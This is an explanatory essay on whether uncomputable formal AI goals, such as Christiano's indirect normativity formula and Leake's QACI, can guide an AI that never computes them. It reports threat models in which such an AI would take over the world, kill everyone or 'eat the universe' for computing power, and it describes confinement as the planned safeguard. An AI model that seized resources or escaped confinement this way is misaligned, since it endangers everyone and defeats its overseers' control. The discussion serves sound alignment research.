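# Whether computability objections apply to formal goals that an AI never computes directly

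## Goals that can be defined but not calculated

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Some of its researchers have proposed writing the goal of a future, very capable AI as a mathematical formula, and several of these formulas are precise but impossible for any computer to evaluate. One defines the goal by what a particular human brain would conclude is good after centuries of reflection. People often object that a machine cannot pursue a goal it cannot calculate. Defenders reply that the AI only has to reason about the formula well enough to tell better actions from worse ones, which doesn't require the AI or anyone else to calculate it.

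*The formal goal is a pointer*, a short essay from April 2024, responds to objections its author kept hearing when explaining QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), Tamsin Leake's proposal to define a goal by what a past user would have answered to other questions. People asked how an AI would do all the simulating, or why not just upload some human minds if technology could do that much, or they simply said, "That's not computable." The essay argues that people who write a goal for an AI do not need to know human values, only to point at them, and that a sufficiently capable AI will find out what they pointed at.

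### Utility functions and pointers

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, higher meaning better. For a chess program the rule can be very short: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for everything people care about, so the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a detour. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* he defines the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good he would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. An AI with this goal would look for the action a with the highest expected utility,

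E[U(w) | do(a)],

which is the average of U over the worlds that might follow from a, each weighted by its probability.

If someone makes the process of reflection precise enough, Christiano's definition fixes a number for every world, including worlds that nobody will ever judge, without listing good things. That makes it a formal goal specification, meaning a mathematical expression that fixes what counts as success, whether or not anyone can evaluate the expression. Christiano had already worked out one such expression in detail in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity means specifying a goal by the process that would determine it, instead of by its content. He did not think this expression adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

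A pointer is a description that picks out a goal without stating its content. A commenter on the 2024 essay gave an everyday example. Someone with no idea what is in a box can still refer to "the contents of the box I see in front of me". How much they need to find out about the contents depends on the decision they face. If they are deciding whether to carry the box alone, they can tilt it to feel its weight. Likewise, resolving the pointer to a formal goal means finding out enough about what the description picks out to rank the available actions.

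### Feasible, intractable, uncomputable

A problem is computable if some program gives the right answer in every case and then stops. Computable problems differ enormously in how much computation they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the usual standard for calling a problem feasible, which is that a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial function of the input's length.

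Perfect play in the game of Nim is easy to calculate. Two players take turns removing matches from piles, as many as they like from one pile at a time, and whoever takes the last match wins. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) uses Nim as its example of a game with a simple and exact test for who is winning. To apply the test, a player writes the pile sizes in binary, one under the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 matches give 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move will lose against correct play. A machine that can run this test can play perfectly, and someone had built one by 1950.

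Chess can also be played perfectly in principle, because its rules force every game to end after a finite number of moves. A machine could follow every continuation to its end and work backward to learn whether a position is won, drawn or lost. Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures give something nearer 10¹⁰⁶. Storing the correct move for every position is also infeasible, since there are about 10⁴³ positions. Perfect chess is therefore computable in principle but intractable, because it would take far more time or memory than will ever be available.

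Other problems cannot be solved even with unlimited time. One is deciding, for an arbitrary program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Each program does one or the other on a given input, so the rule that assigns the right answer to every case is well defined. It is also uncomputable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case. The result goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 and 1937.

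Suppose somebody has written a program H that takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always reports correctly whether that program stops on that input. A second program, D, can then use H to check whether a given program stops when it receives its own text as input. D does the opposite of what H reports: it loops forever if H outputs "stops", and it stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, H's report about D is therefore wrong in either case, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

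A question can be uncomputable in general and still be answerable in particular cases. For example, a program with a single print command clearly halts, and a bare endless loop clearly does not. Turing proved that no single method can decide whether every program halts, but we can still find the answer for many individual programs using arguments specific to them. The halting question is also limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, without ever signalling that they have settled.

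### Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity prior

A formula for the output of one simulated brain after a fixed number of steps is computable, though intractable. QACI and similar goals are uncomputable because they also rely on a measure of how simple a hypothesis is, which cannot be computed.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity, because one line of code can print them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself will output it.

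No program can compute this quantity for every string. If one could, a search program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The search program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would output a string that, by definition, no program that short can output. The contradiction resembles the Berry paradox, in which "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" is itself a definition of fifty-seven letters. Running every shorter program to check that none outputs the string doesn't work either, because some would still be running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. A search can therefore establish only an upper bound, the length of the shortest program found so far.

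The simplicity prior turns the same idea into probabilities. A prior is the probability distribution a reasoner starts from before seeing the evidence. Ray Solomonoff's construction from the 1960s gives each program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable. The prior probability M(x) of data x is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists the advantages of such distributions: they give some probability to every computable sequence of observations, they favour simpler hypotheses, and they predict as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error.

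The general form of the simplicity prior, M, is also uncomputable. Suppose a program could calculate M. A second program could then use it to write a sequence of bits, always choosing the bit with the lower probability under M. Each new bit would at least halve the sequence's probability, so after n bits that probability would be at most 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero. But the sequence comes from a program of some fixed length L, so its probability can never fall below 2⁻ᴸ, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't apply to versions that cap the length and running time of the programs, but those versions leave out some hypotheses.

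*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* shows why a goal would include something that can be defined but not calculated. The formula has to locate a past user in the world, but nobody can give it a complete description of that world, so it uses every computable hypothesis about the world, weighted by simplicity. The sketch calls the result "highly uncomputable" and expresses the hope that a powerful AI could approximate it, since even a human can make some helpful guesses about which actions it would favour. This is a reason for hope more than an argument, because someone who can make a helpful guess about one case may still be unable to rank many reliably.

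### Two kinds of not knowing

A person can know every term in a formula and still have to guess its value. Garrabrant and colleagues explain this kind of guessing with a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. If the output depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, thinking will not help, and someone has to look at the coin. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, the definition of π already determines the answer, and a person who does not know it has not worked it out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the second case logical uncertainty and defines it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. More loosely, a person has the definitions but has not had time to work out what follows from them.

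Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a digit of π that a reasoner has not yet calculated. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, in the logician's sense that the first statement cannot be true and the second false. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners are not, and a sensible one who has not done the calculation would give the 7 a probability of about 10 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that learns to do this for late digits of π, assuming they are hard to predict, though they call it "ultimately impractical".

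An AI with an uncomputable goal would face both kinds of uncertainty, about which world it is in and about what the formula yields for that world. Observation can reduce the first. The AI must reason about the second, and observation helps there only when it gives the AI something new to reason from. Christiano's defence of indirect goals relies on the second kind. He expects an AI that is unsure what he would conclude on reflection to act sensibly in light of that uncertainty. He allows that the approach may prove untenable, and considers that a question about the AI's internal structure.

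### Three objections in one phrase

"That's not computable" may mean that humans cannot compute the goal. This is true of every proposal at issue, but it is a weak objection, because people routinely state goals they cannot evaluate. For example, the definition of checkmate is easy to learn, but nobody knows whether White can force it from the opening position. The remark about uploading human minds is partly a version of this objection, since it depends on the assumption that someone must calculate the goal with some precision before it is useful.

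The objection may also mean that the AI cannot compute the goal exactly. If the formula is uncomputable, no increase in speed or memory will let the AI compute it in every case. But an approximation can still be useful. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of Christiano's proposal, compares his utility function to the number of primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. That number has around 4 × 10²⁹ digits, so nobody could write it out. Yet the prime number theorem, which says roughly how densely primes occur among large numbers, gives its size to within about one part in 10³⁰. Shannon also used an approximation for chess, because perfect play would require too much computation. He scored positions by a rough formula that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for mobility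 and weak pawns, and then had the machine look a few moves ahead.

The real disagreement is over whether the AI can estimate the goal well enough to act on it. Primes and chess are weaker precedents than they seem. A theorem supports the estimate of the primes. Shannon's piece values were generalizations from a great many finished games, and he warned that particular positions could probably contradict any such principle. For the verdict of an idealized reflection, there is no theorem and no record of finished reflections to check a guess against. Defenders rely on the AI's general knowledge of people. *The formal goal is a pointer* assumes that a self-improving AI will end up with a far better model of human values than humans have. But better knowledge may not remove a problem raised in the critical essay of 2023. It argues that if the reflecting brain settles on a utility function that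 is only close to the right one, an AI that optimizes it hard may produce a very different world from the one intended. An AI's own estimation errors could plausibly do the same. A commenter on the 2024 essay noted that the AI must be confident enough in its early guesses to do anything useful, and asked what would keep it from making a catastrophic mistake before it is smart enough to understand the values it was given.

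## Two specifications written without being meant to run

Paul Christiano's 2012 formula and QACI both define a goal by what one particular person would decide in circumstances that never occur. Neither was written with the expectation that a machine would carry out the calculation. Christiano's formula places a model of the person's brain in an imaginary computer, while QACI leaves the user at their own desk, at a moment in the past, and changes one file.

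Other proposals follow the same pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition defines the goal as what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA would have an AI work out which agents brought it into existence, infer their goals from a formal measure of goal-directedness, and help them.

### A brain, a computer and a number

Christiano's construction, published in April 2012, has three parts: H, a mathematical model of one human brain; T, a hypothetical computer with unlimited time and memory; and U, the number that T returns when the person modelled by H has finished using it.

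Nobody knows how to write H by hand, so the definition obtains it by search. Someone records a person's brain with neuroimaging equipment, and the formula refers to a program that a brute-force search through all programs would find to fit the recordings. This search takes only a few lines to describe, but running it is infeasible because there are 2ᴸ strings of L bits that might be programs. At 1,000 bits that is about 10³⁰¹ candidates, and a program that behaves like a brain would surely be much longer. The search alone therefore makes the calculation infeasible, even without the work of simulating the person's thinking.

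The search might also find the wrong program. Four months before the proposal, *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) described this problem for definitions of a person as the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program may consist essentially of that description. It would predict the recordings correctly but would not isolate the person, and the next step needs a model of the person alone, which the formula can connect to a different environment.

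The LessWrong essay *human minds are fragile* raises a different worry about Christiano's proposal. It argues that a small dose of LSD, or damage to part of the frontal lobe, can transform someone's judgement, so a simple description of a brain may easily go wrong too. A reply is evidently Christiano's, since its writer apologises for never having named the proposal. It draws the opposite conclusion, that if slightly wrong models behave very differently from the person, observations will expose them quickly. This is a good answer for errors that affect behaviour during the recordings, but it is less reassuring about an error that would only show after the model had been reflecting for a century.

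Somebody also has to choose the conditions in which H thinks. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people reason worse and are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But the ability to go hungry also seems to be part of what makes people care about the suffering of others. Choosing such details is a moral decision, even if it looks technical.

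T is easier to define. It could be a Turing machine with an input tape, or a formal description of Python running with unlimited memory. To the person inside, T is a terminal that finishes any computation that halts. Christiano expected the person to begin by making the surroundings pleasant and creating some company, perhaps copies of themselves or simulations of other people. This community could then take as long as it liked to decide what should be done in the real world. Some of its computations might be too large for our universe ever to carry out, but the formula only refers to their results.

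The process ends by returning U. The 2012 version takes no input and defines a single number, whereas U(w) in Christiano's later version on Arbital scores a possible world w. An AI can still have a reason to behave well under the 2012 version, because the AI is a program and the people inside T can simulate it. They might decide to return a high number if the simulated AI treats humans well and a low number if it doesn't. U would then depend on what the AI's program does, so an AI that tries to make U high should act as they would want. They could even examine how the AI reasons about them before choosing the number.

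If the person accidentally starts a program that never stops, T never returns anything. The definition must then stipulate a value for U, and any fixed value would give every action the AI could take the same score. Christiano saw that such an accident could be catastrophic. T could protect the person by interrupting anything that runs for more than some limit, such as a million years. But he wanted the person to eventually be able to run computations of any length, and a time limit would stop very long computations as well as endless ones. One early reader suggested giving T an instruction that always reports correctly whether a program will halt. Turing proved that no real computer can have such an instruction, but T is imaginary. The reader thought the instruction would make the AI's reasoning about U only a little harder.

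Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution. In the reply under *human minds are fragile*, he separates two ideas in the 2012 post. One is the "box", which replaces a person with the simplest model that matches their observed behaviour. He writes that later work has mostly superseded this part and that it was probably never necessary. The other idea, which he considers more important and calls explicit extrapolation, is to define what someone values by what they would actually do in a favourable environment. He later redefined the goal in ways that depend less on an AI understanding such a formula from the start.

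### How QACI finds a past user

QACI comes from Orthogonal, an organisation that Tamsin Leake founded in 2023 to work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. Orthogonal's plan was to write a formal goal that would lead to good worlds, and to design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. QACI was its best candidate for the goal. The founding announcement, *Orthogonal*, mentions several researchers who intended to work there full-time. *The QACI alignment plan* is an index of posts that was meant to be kept up to date. Nobody is known to have built an AI with QACI as its goal, and it is unclear whether Orthogonal was still developing the proposal in 2025 and 2026.

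In the most detailed version, from 2023, Leake and Persson wrote the whole goal as mathematics and judged that most of the critical details were in place. Their formula cannot refer to "Tamsin's laptop" or to a date, since neither has a built-in mathematical meaning. It has to locate the user from scratch among all computable universes, using blobs, which are long and nearly unique strings of data.

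The formula contains three blobs. The question blob, q, is a file that really existed on the user's computer. The two observation blobs are μ₁, which dates from before q, and μ₂, which dates from after q but before the AI starts. The observations can be huge. Leake and Persson would probably include a full explanation of QACI, the AI's own code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model, partly to give the AI a better idea of where it is and how people are running it.

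A world-state is a complete description of a universe at one moment. The formula considers every possible initial world-state α and gives each a weight P(α). For the laws of physics, Leake and Persson sketch a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any quantum algorithm. They reason that at least one of its possible inputs must implement our own physics. In simplified notation, the weight of a later state ω′ in the future of a state ω is

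F(ω, ω′) = Σₙ c/(n + 1)² · pₙ(ω, ω′).

Here n is a number of time steps, pₙ(ω, ω′) is the weight with which ω leads to ω′ in n steps, Σₙ is the sum over all n from zero upward, and c is a constant that makes the time weights add up to 1. The square in the denominator makes the time weights shrink slowly, so a state after a billion steps still has a time weight of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the weight halved at every step instead, it would by then have some 300 million zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit, and events late in a universe's history would count for practically nothing.

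To find a blob in a world-state, the formula uses a pair of programs, f and g. The program f takes a world-state apart into the blob b and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ (tau). The program g puts them together again:

f(ω) = (b, τ) and g(b, τ) = ω.

Once g works, it can also combine τ with a different blob b′ of the same length. The result of this counterfactual insertion, γ(b′) = g(b′, τ), is a world-state in which the user's computer holds b′ where it really held b. Leake and Persson call γ a blob location because knowing how to replace a blob implies knowing where it is.

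Countless pairs of programs would satisfy these two equations, and most of them have nothing to do with a file on a computer. The formula therefore weights them. Leaving out some details, the weight of a location is proportional to

K(f, g) · Σ S(ω, γ(b′)) / t(b′),

where the sum runs over every possible blob b′ of the right length. K(f, g) is the simplicity of the two programs, which is higher when they are shorter. It counts against a pair that has the blob written into its own code, since a long random blob makes the code long. S measures how much of their past the real and the altered world-state have in common, so it favours changing the file without changing the rest of history. Finally, t(b′) is the time f and g take to run when the blob is b′, which penalizes programs that do a great deal of computing of their own.

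For each pair of programs, the formula uses the world-states with the highest weight F among those where the pair works, in effect the nearest in time. This guards against someone planting copies of the blob elsewhere. All the searches also share a string ξ (xi) of background information, so that K does not penalize the same information several times. For example, ξ might describe how to read a certain laptop's memory from the physical state of the world, so that each search only has to add a date and a range of memory.

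Even one weight is infeasible to calculate. For a blob of a million bits, the sum over b′ has 2^(1,000,000) terms, a number with more than 300,000 digits, and each term requires a complete world-state. There are also infinitely many initial states and infinitely many programs to consider.

### One question through the scheme

Suppose a user's laptop generated a file of a million random bits one morning, displayed it as a question, and gave the user until evening to save a reply. The real file was noise, so the user's actual reply doesn't matter.

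The formula locates μ₁ in some universe, then locates q and μ₂ in its future, and requires the state with μ₂ to come after the state with q. It then replaces q with another question, q′, for which Leake and Persson suggest the text "return a good scoring of actions". The new blob must be exactly as long as the old one, so the text's 32 characters take 256 bits in the usual encoding and 999,744 zeros fill the rest of the file. The formula now refers to the futures of this altered world. The user sits down as before, but finds a readable request on the screen, thinks about it all day and saves an answer r.

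The formula still has to find that answer. The laptop attaches a signature s to whatever the user saves, and the weight of r as the answer to q′ is

Q(r | q′) = Σ L(γ),

where L(γ) is the weight of a blob location as described above. The sum covers every way of locating the signed string, r followed by s, in the future of the world with q′ in it.

Leake and Persson want the signature to be infeasible for the AI to calculate by any method, but feasible for people to calculate separately. One option is to produce it on a quantum computer and keep the AI on ordinary hardware. The signature should also take longer to calculate than the programs f and g can run. Otherwise, some choice of f could produce valid signatures and "find" answers that no user wrote. They want this step to be infeasible for the AI, whereas elsewhere they only accept that a step is infeasible.

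The answer r has to be mathematics written in some formal language, and it should evaluate to a scoring function u, which gives a number to each action open to the AI. The formula ignores any text that isn't valid mathematics or that evaluates to something else. Because Q gives a weight to every possible text, not only the most likely one, the formula can discard any number of failures and use the rest. That makes QACI less vulnerable to failures than Christiano's U, where a single endless computation leaves the process without a result.

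A day is hardly enough time to work out how to score the actions of a superintelligent machine, so the user can write an answer that refers to the query function itself. For instance, the user might spend the day making notes and then save an expression that means "the scoring function that results from asking this same user the following question", with the notes included in the new question. Evaluating that expression involves a second altered world, where the same user begins the same morning with no memory of the first version's day and reads the notes. The second version can pass the problem on to a third, or ask a thousand versions about separate parts of it. These repeated days can add up to centuries of reflection, as long as each message fits in the file and some version eventually gives an answer that does not refer to another question.

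All of this happens within one hypothesis about where the blobs are. The final formula combines the hypotheses. If it does so by averaging, the score of an action a is

Score(a) = Σₕ W(h) · Σᵤ Q̂ₕ(u) · u(a).

A hypothesis h consists of an initial state α, the shared information ξ, and locations for μ₁, μ₂ and q. Its weight W(h) is the product of P(α), the simplicity of ξ, and the weights of the three locations. Q̂ₕ(u) is the share of valid answers under h that amount to the scoring function u, and u(a) is u's score for action a.

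The formula uses shares because the signed answer may be easier to find under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose two hypotheses have the same weight W, but the answers have a total weight of 0.1 under one and 0.001 under the other. If the formula used these raw weights, the first hypothesis would count a hundred times as much merely because its answers were easier to find. Leake and Persson rescale both totals to 1 because they think that once the observations and the question are in place, the formula should get the answer however hard it is to find.

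They are less sure about the averaging and mention an alternative, Rose bargaining, a rule by a writer called Diffractor that might make it harder for some scoring functions to gain influence by threatening others.

In this version the AI makes only one choice, picking an action from a finite set of bit strings, which somebody then executes. The goal assigns numbers to actions rather than outcomes, so strictly it is not a utility function. Leake and Persson considered having the user return a utility function instead, but saw no advantage in it and did not think it would make the goal easier for the AI to guess.

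### Which parts are intractable and which are uncomputable

Whether Christiano's U is computable depends on the search for H and the process inside T. The search must end if it only considers programs up to some fixed length and running time, because it then has finitely many candidates. If the process inside T also halts, a computer with enough memory and time could repeat it step by step and read off U. U would then be computable but intractable.

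Without a limit on running time, finding the simplest program that fits the recordings is as hard as computing Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can do in general. If the definition gives U a special value when T runs forever, computing U also requires determining whether T halts, which is a halting problem. The reader's suggested halting instruction goes further by making an uncomputable operation available at every step of the person's reflection.

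The obvious obstacle to computing QACI is its measure of simplicity, K, but Leake and Persson leave K's exact definition open. They suggest a version based on what a universal machine has on its tape after a certain number of steps. If the weights also decrease with the number of steps, a computer could approximate this measure to any precision by adding up the heaviest terms and bounding the contribution of the rest.

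That would not be enough to make QACI computable, because Leake and Persson only allow f and g to be programs that halt on every input, and no program can tell in general which programs those are. For any program and input, we can write a second program that ignores its own input, runs the first program on the given input, and then stops. The second program halts on every input exactly when the first one halts on the given input, so a reliable test for programs that always halt would solve the halting problem.

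The user's answer can also define something that no program can compute, as the formula for QACI does, because the answer is an expression in a formal language and need not be a program. The user could even ask for the scoring function that an imaginary computer would produce if it had an instruction that determines whether any given program halts.

None of this proves that the final scores are uncomputable, since a formula with uncomputable parts can have a simple value. For example, multiplying an uncomputable number by zero gives zero. Because the AI chooses from a finite set of actions, some trivial program prints the best one. Likewise, if Christiano's U is a single finite number, some program prints it and stops. But nobody knows which programs these are, and there is no general method for finding the values of formulas of this kind.

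### What is left for the AI to guess

Once every term of the QACI formula has an exact definition, each action has a definite score, even though the formula includes weights for different universes, locations and answers. Those weights are part of the definition, just as the chance of each face is part of the definition of a die's average roll. A fair die averages exactly 3.5, although nobody knows how the next throw will land. No term in the formula represents the possibility that someone has miscalculated or run out of time.

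All the logical uncertainty is in the AI. Leake and Persson describe the AI simply as a program that tries to satisfy a scoring of actions by making a guess with a high expected score. It does not know what the user would have written, so it has to estimate this from whatever it can work out about people, computers and the blobs.

This even changes how the AI deals with questions of fact. Ordinarily, an AI that didn't know whether its user lived in Paris or Lima would be uncertain about the world. QACI's formula contains the observations as fixed strings and already includes every universe that contains them, each with its proper weight. The AI therefore faces a mathematical question about how much weight the formula gives to universes with a user in Paris. It can still learn from evidence, because μ₁ and μ₂ may contain the user's address, but it learns by working out more of what the formula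 implies. Leake and Persson also consider observations that fetch data from the internet when the AI consults them. The AI would treat these as fixed too, though in practice it would be looking things up.

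## Why a goal might not need to be computed

If the formula fixes every score and the AI has to guess them, the defence of an uncomputable goal depends on whether guessing is enough. One early reader of Christiano's 2012 proposal thought it was, and said so in reply to another who had assumed that the plan needed enormous hardware to run a team of simulated researchers. The first reader answered that an AI whose goal is to follow whatever utility function program X would output only has to reason about what X would probably output, without running X, so people could give the goal to a self-improving AI that starts out on weak hardware.

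Leake defended the same idea in 2023, in a dialogue that explains QACI through characters from the anime series *Evangelion*. Misato asks how the AI could compute the whole universe, which she suspects is uncomputable. Ritsuko replies that an AI could only ever have maximized expected utility "by making reasonable guesses". Her example is whether Shinji, the third person in the room, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. If someone wrote this as a question about every universe that starts simply and eventually contains this room, an exact answer would require computing history from the beginning, but anyone who knows Shinji would still guess his father.

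### The argument in four premises

Both defences rely on the same steps:

1. A goal specification is valid if it fixes the right ranking of the available actions.
2. To act on the goal, an agent needs only beliefs about that ranking.
3. People already have some such beliefs.
4. A system at least as capable as people can form them too.

Orthogonal's research plan adopts something close to premise 1. It counts a goal as good if it would lead an oracle with unlimited computing power to take desirable actions. Researchers then have to design an AI with limited computing power that is good enough to take satisfactory actions. Orthogonal wants the goal to be "eventually aligned", meaning it gives good results from some level of capability upward, instead of only up to some level. Whoever launches the AI must therefore make sure it has already passed that level.

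A valid goal can be useless to the agent that has it. Suppose the combination of a safe is the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit number chosen to be hard to factor. The instruction "enter the smaller factor" specifies the combination as precisely as a note listing the digits, but only the note helps someone open the safe. Premise 1 is true if "valid" means correct, but it then does not imply that anyone can use the specification.

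On Arbital, Christiano takes advantage of the freedom that premise 1 allows. An AI that maximizes the expected value of his U(w) needs a probability for each possible world w and an exact meaning for "do(a)", the supposition that it takes action a. He therefore suggests scoring actions directly:

U′(a) = how good he would judge action a to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

The reflection can now also settle the questions about probability and "do(a)". Christiano admits that this feels like a bit of a cheat, though he thinks the feeling is an illusion. The new definition lets people avoid committing to a particular decision theory, but he thinks it does not remove the algorithmic problem, because a successful AI must still be able to reason about such quantities.

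Premise 2 is plausible for a single choice. An agent with two options only needs a view on which one the formula probably ranks higher, and decision theory covers how to act when that view is uncertain. But someone in the 2012 discussion replied that running program X might be necessary in practice, and that the AI might then "eat the universe" to get enough computing power. Even an agent that can act on rough beliefs will usually expect to do better with more accurate ones, and computing power helps it get them.

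Leake accepts that QACI carries this danger. The formula scores only the AI's output, so the AI has no goal about the world around it. Ritsuko says the AI would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power if it could. The plan is therefore to confine the AI so that it can predictably influence the outside world only through its one action, and to have it halt once it has chosen that action. Premise 2 can therefore be true of an AI that would still compute as much of its goal as it could.

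Christiano illustrated premise 3 in 2012 with the example of torture. People strongly suspect that his U would count torturing humans as bad, so an AI that can follow any reasoning people can follow will know to avoid it. This belief about U depends on the reflection working roughly as its designers expect. A reply in the 2012 discussion made the condition explicit: the process has to work, and for the reasons people believe it works. If the person inside the imaginary computer went mad after ten years, everyone could be right that torture is bad and still be wrong about U.

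Human beliefs also cover some comparisons much better than others. The question about Shinji is easy because one answer is likely and the other is absurd. The choices facing a powerful AI may be much closer. In QACI, the action could be a Linux command that somebody then runs, and Ritsuko expects the command to build and launch a better AI. Hardly anyone has a useful opinion about which of two designs for that second AI a user would prefer after centuries of reflection.

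Misato next objects to premise 4. She points out that Ritsuko can guess what Shinji is thinking because they are both human, and asks why an alien machine should be able to do the same. Ritsuko answers that the AI could ask people. She doubts that it would need to ask them often, but considers the possibility a kind of existence proof that it can reach reasonable answers.

This answer fits badly with the rest of the plan, because an AI that must stay confined until it returns one action and halts cannot interview people first. It could launch a successor that does, but it would have to choose the successor without people's help. It may still learn a lot from the observations in its formula, including any language model they contain. Language models now routinely make guesses like the one about Shinji, so Misato's worry about an alien mind is weaker than it was in 2023. But they learned to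 do so from text that people wrote, and an AI with a formal goal also has to recognize that its formula relates to people.

People usually start with an explanation of QACI in ordinary language, but the AI starts with the mathematics, and Ritsuko says that nobody tells it, at the conceptual level, that this mathematics points to the world it is in. An AI could be better than people at proofs, planning and prediction and still not recognize this. In 2012, one critic gave an example in which a cryptographic hash hides the brain data, so people can tell what a formula implies but the AI cannot. The critic doubted that asking people would help, because it was unclear what the AI would ask, or how people could answer when they don't know how to express "torture" in formal terms.

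### Solving the two problems separately

In Leake's dialogue, Shinji then asks what would happen if the mathematics described strange alien worlds instead of this one. Ritsuko agrees that this is a problem but refuses to discuss it yet. The formula has to point to the right Shinji in the right world, and the AI has to be good at solving the problem the formula defines. Ritsuko treats these as two separate problems, and her rule is to solve each one assuming the other is solved. Otherwise a critic can answer every point about one by raising a worry about the other.

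The rule helps diagnose failures. More computing power may help if a formula specifies the right person and the AI guesses that person's verdict badly, but if the formula specifies the wrong person, a better estimator will only find the wrong person's verdict more reliably.

But two solutions found separately don't always fit together. Suppose an engineer writes a repair manual assuming that its readers will understand every word, while a school trains mechanics assuming that manuals use simple language. The mechanics then can't follow the manual. Similarly, researchers could write a formula that leads to good actions when an AI estimates it perfectly, and build an AI that is good at estimating easier formulas. They would still need to show that this AI can estimate this formula well enough.

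Misato warns that in QACI, any AI launched after the question, whether this one or a rival, could fill the future with forged answers for the formula to find instead of the user's. Whether the formula points to the right answers therefore depends partly on what AIs can do. Scoring only the AI's output, in turn, makes it necessary to confine the AI. A commenter on the dialogue argued that, with so many constraints, the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked at all. The commenter wanted a system that starts working gradually, so that people could increase its capabilities only as far as needed.

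Ritsuko's rule would be safer if each assumption included a level of ability. Researchers working on the formula would then ask whether it leads to good actions when estimated by an AI with a stated amount of computing power and a stated kind of error. This question is harder to answer than the one about an unlimited oracle, and it requires knowing something about the AI before the formula is finished.

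### A criterion of rightness and a way of deciding

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about objective consequentialism, which, as Andrić (2016) roughly defines it, requires people always to choose the act whose actual results will be best. Nobody can trace all the consequences of even a small act. Defenders often reply that the doctrine is a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, and that people can use a different decision procedure to choose what to do. R. Eugene Bales drew this distinction for utilitarianism in 1971. In 1984 Peter Railton argued that someone committed to the best outcomes may do better by not always calculating them. For example, a husband who visits his wife out of affection may do more good than one who first works out the benefits of the trip.

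A formal goal resembles a criterion of rightness, and the AI's reasoning resembles a decision procedure. If the distinction between the two is sound in ethics, a standard can be correct even when the person trying to meet it never evaluates it, which supports premises 1 and 2.

Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argues that objective consequentialism demands something people cannot do. She relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person is obligated to do something only if they can do it. Her analogy is a chess game against Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion. Some sequence of legal moves would defeat him, and she is physically able to play every move in it, yet she cannot beat him. Similarly, she argues, people cannot produce the best available consequences, even though they can perform each of the acts they must choose from.

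Erik Carlson replied in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999). He doubts that people typically cannot produce the best consequences, and adds that in any sense in which they cannot, the doctrine does not require them to. The main defence is to apply the doctrine only to acts that a person can perform, so it never obliges a non-swimmer to swim. Qizilbash's comment, *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1999), has the same main title as the original article. He finds that Howard-Snyder doesn't take this defence seriously enough, but thinks related arguments about "ought" and "can" discredit even the restricted doctrine. Howard-Snyder defended her argument against both critics in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999). In a later chapter, Andrić criticizes Carlson's objections but still concludes that the doctrine is compatible with the principle that "ought"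 implies "can".

The Karpov example also shows why it helps little that some trivial program prints the best of an AI's finitely many actions. A beginner can make the moves that would beat Karpov, but doesn't know which moves they are. In the same way, a computer can print the best action without being able to identify it as the best.

As a moral objection, however, Howard-Snyder's argument has little force against a formal goal. The relevant question is how much worse the AI's choice is than the best one. An AI that picks the second-best action has not broken an obligation, and nobody needs to decide whether blaming it would be fair.

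A different objection is that such a standard gives no guidance. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences because they spread so far, for instance by changing which people are later born. A common response is to aim for the highest expected utility instead of the best actual result. Fred Feldman objected in 2006 that this is no more practical, because calculating expected utilities requires knowing every alternative, every possible outcome of each, and the probabilities and values of those outcomes.

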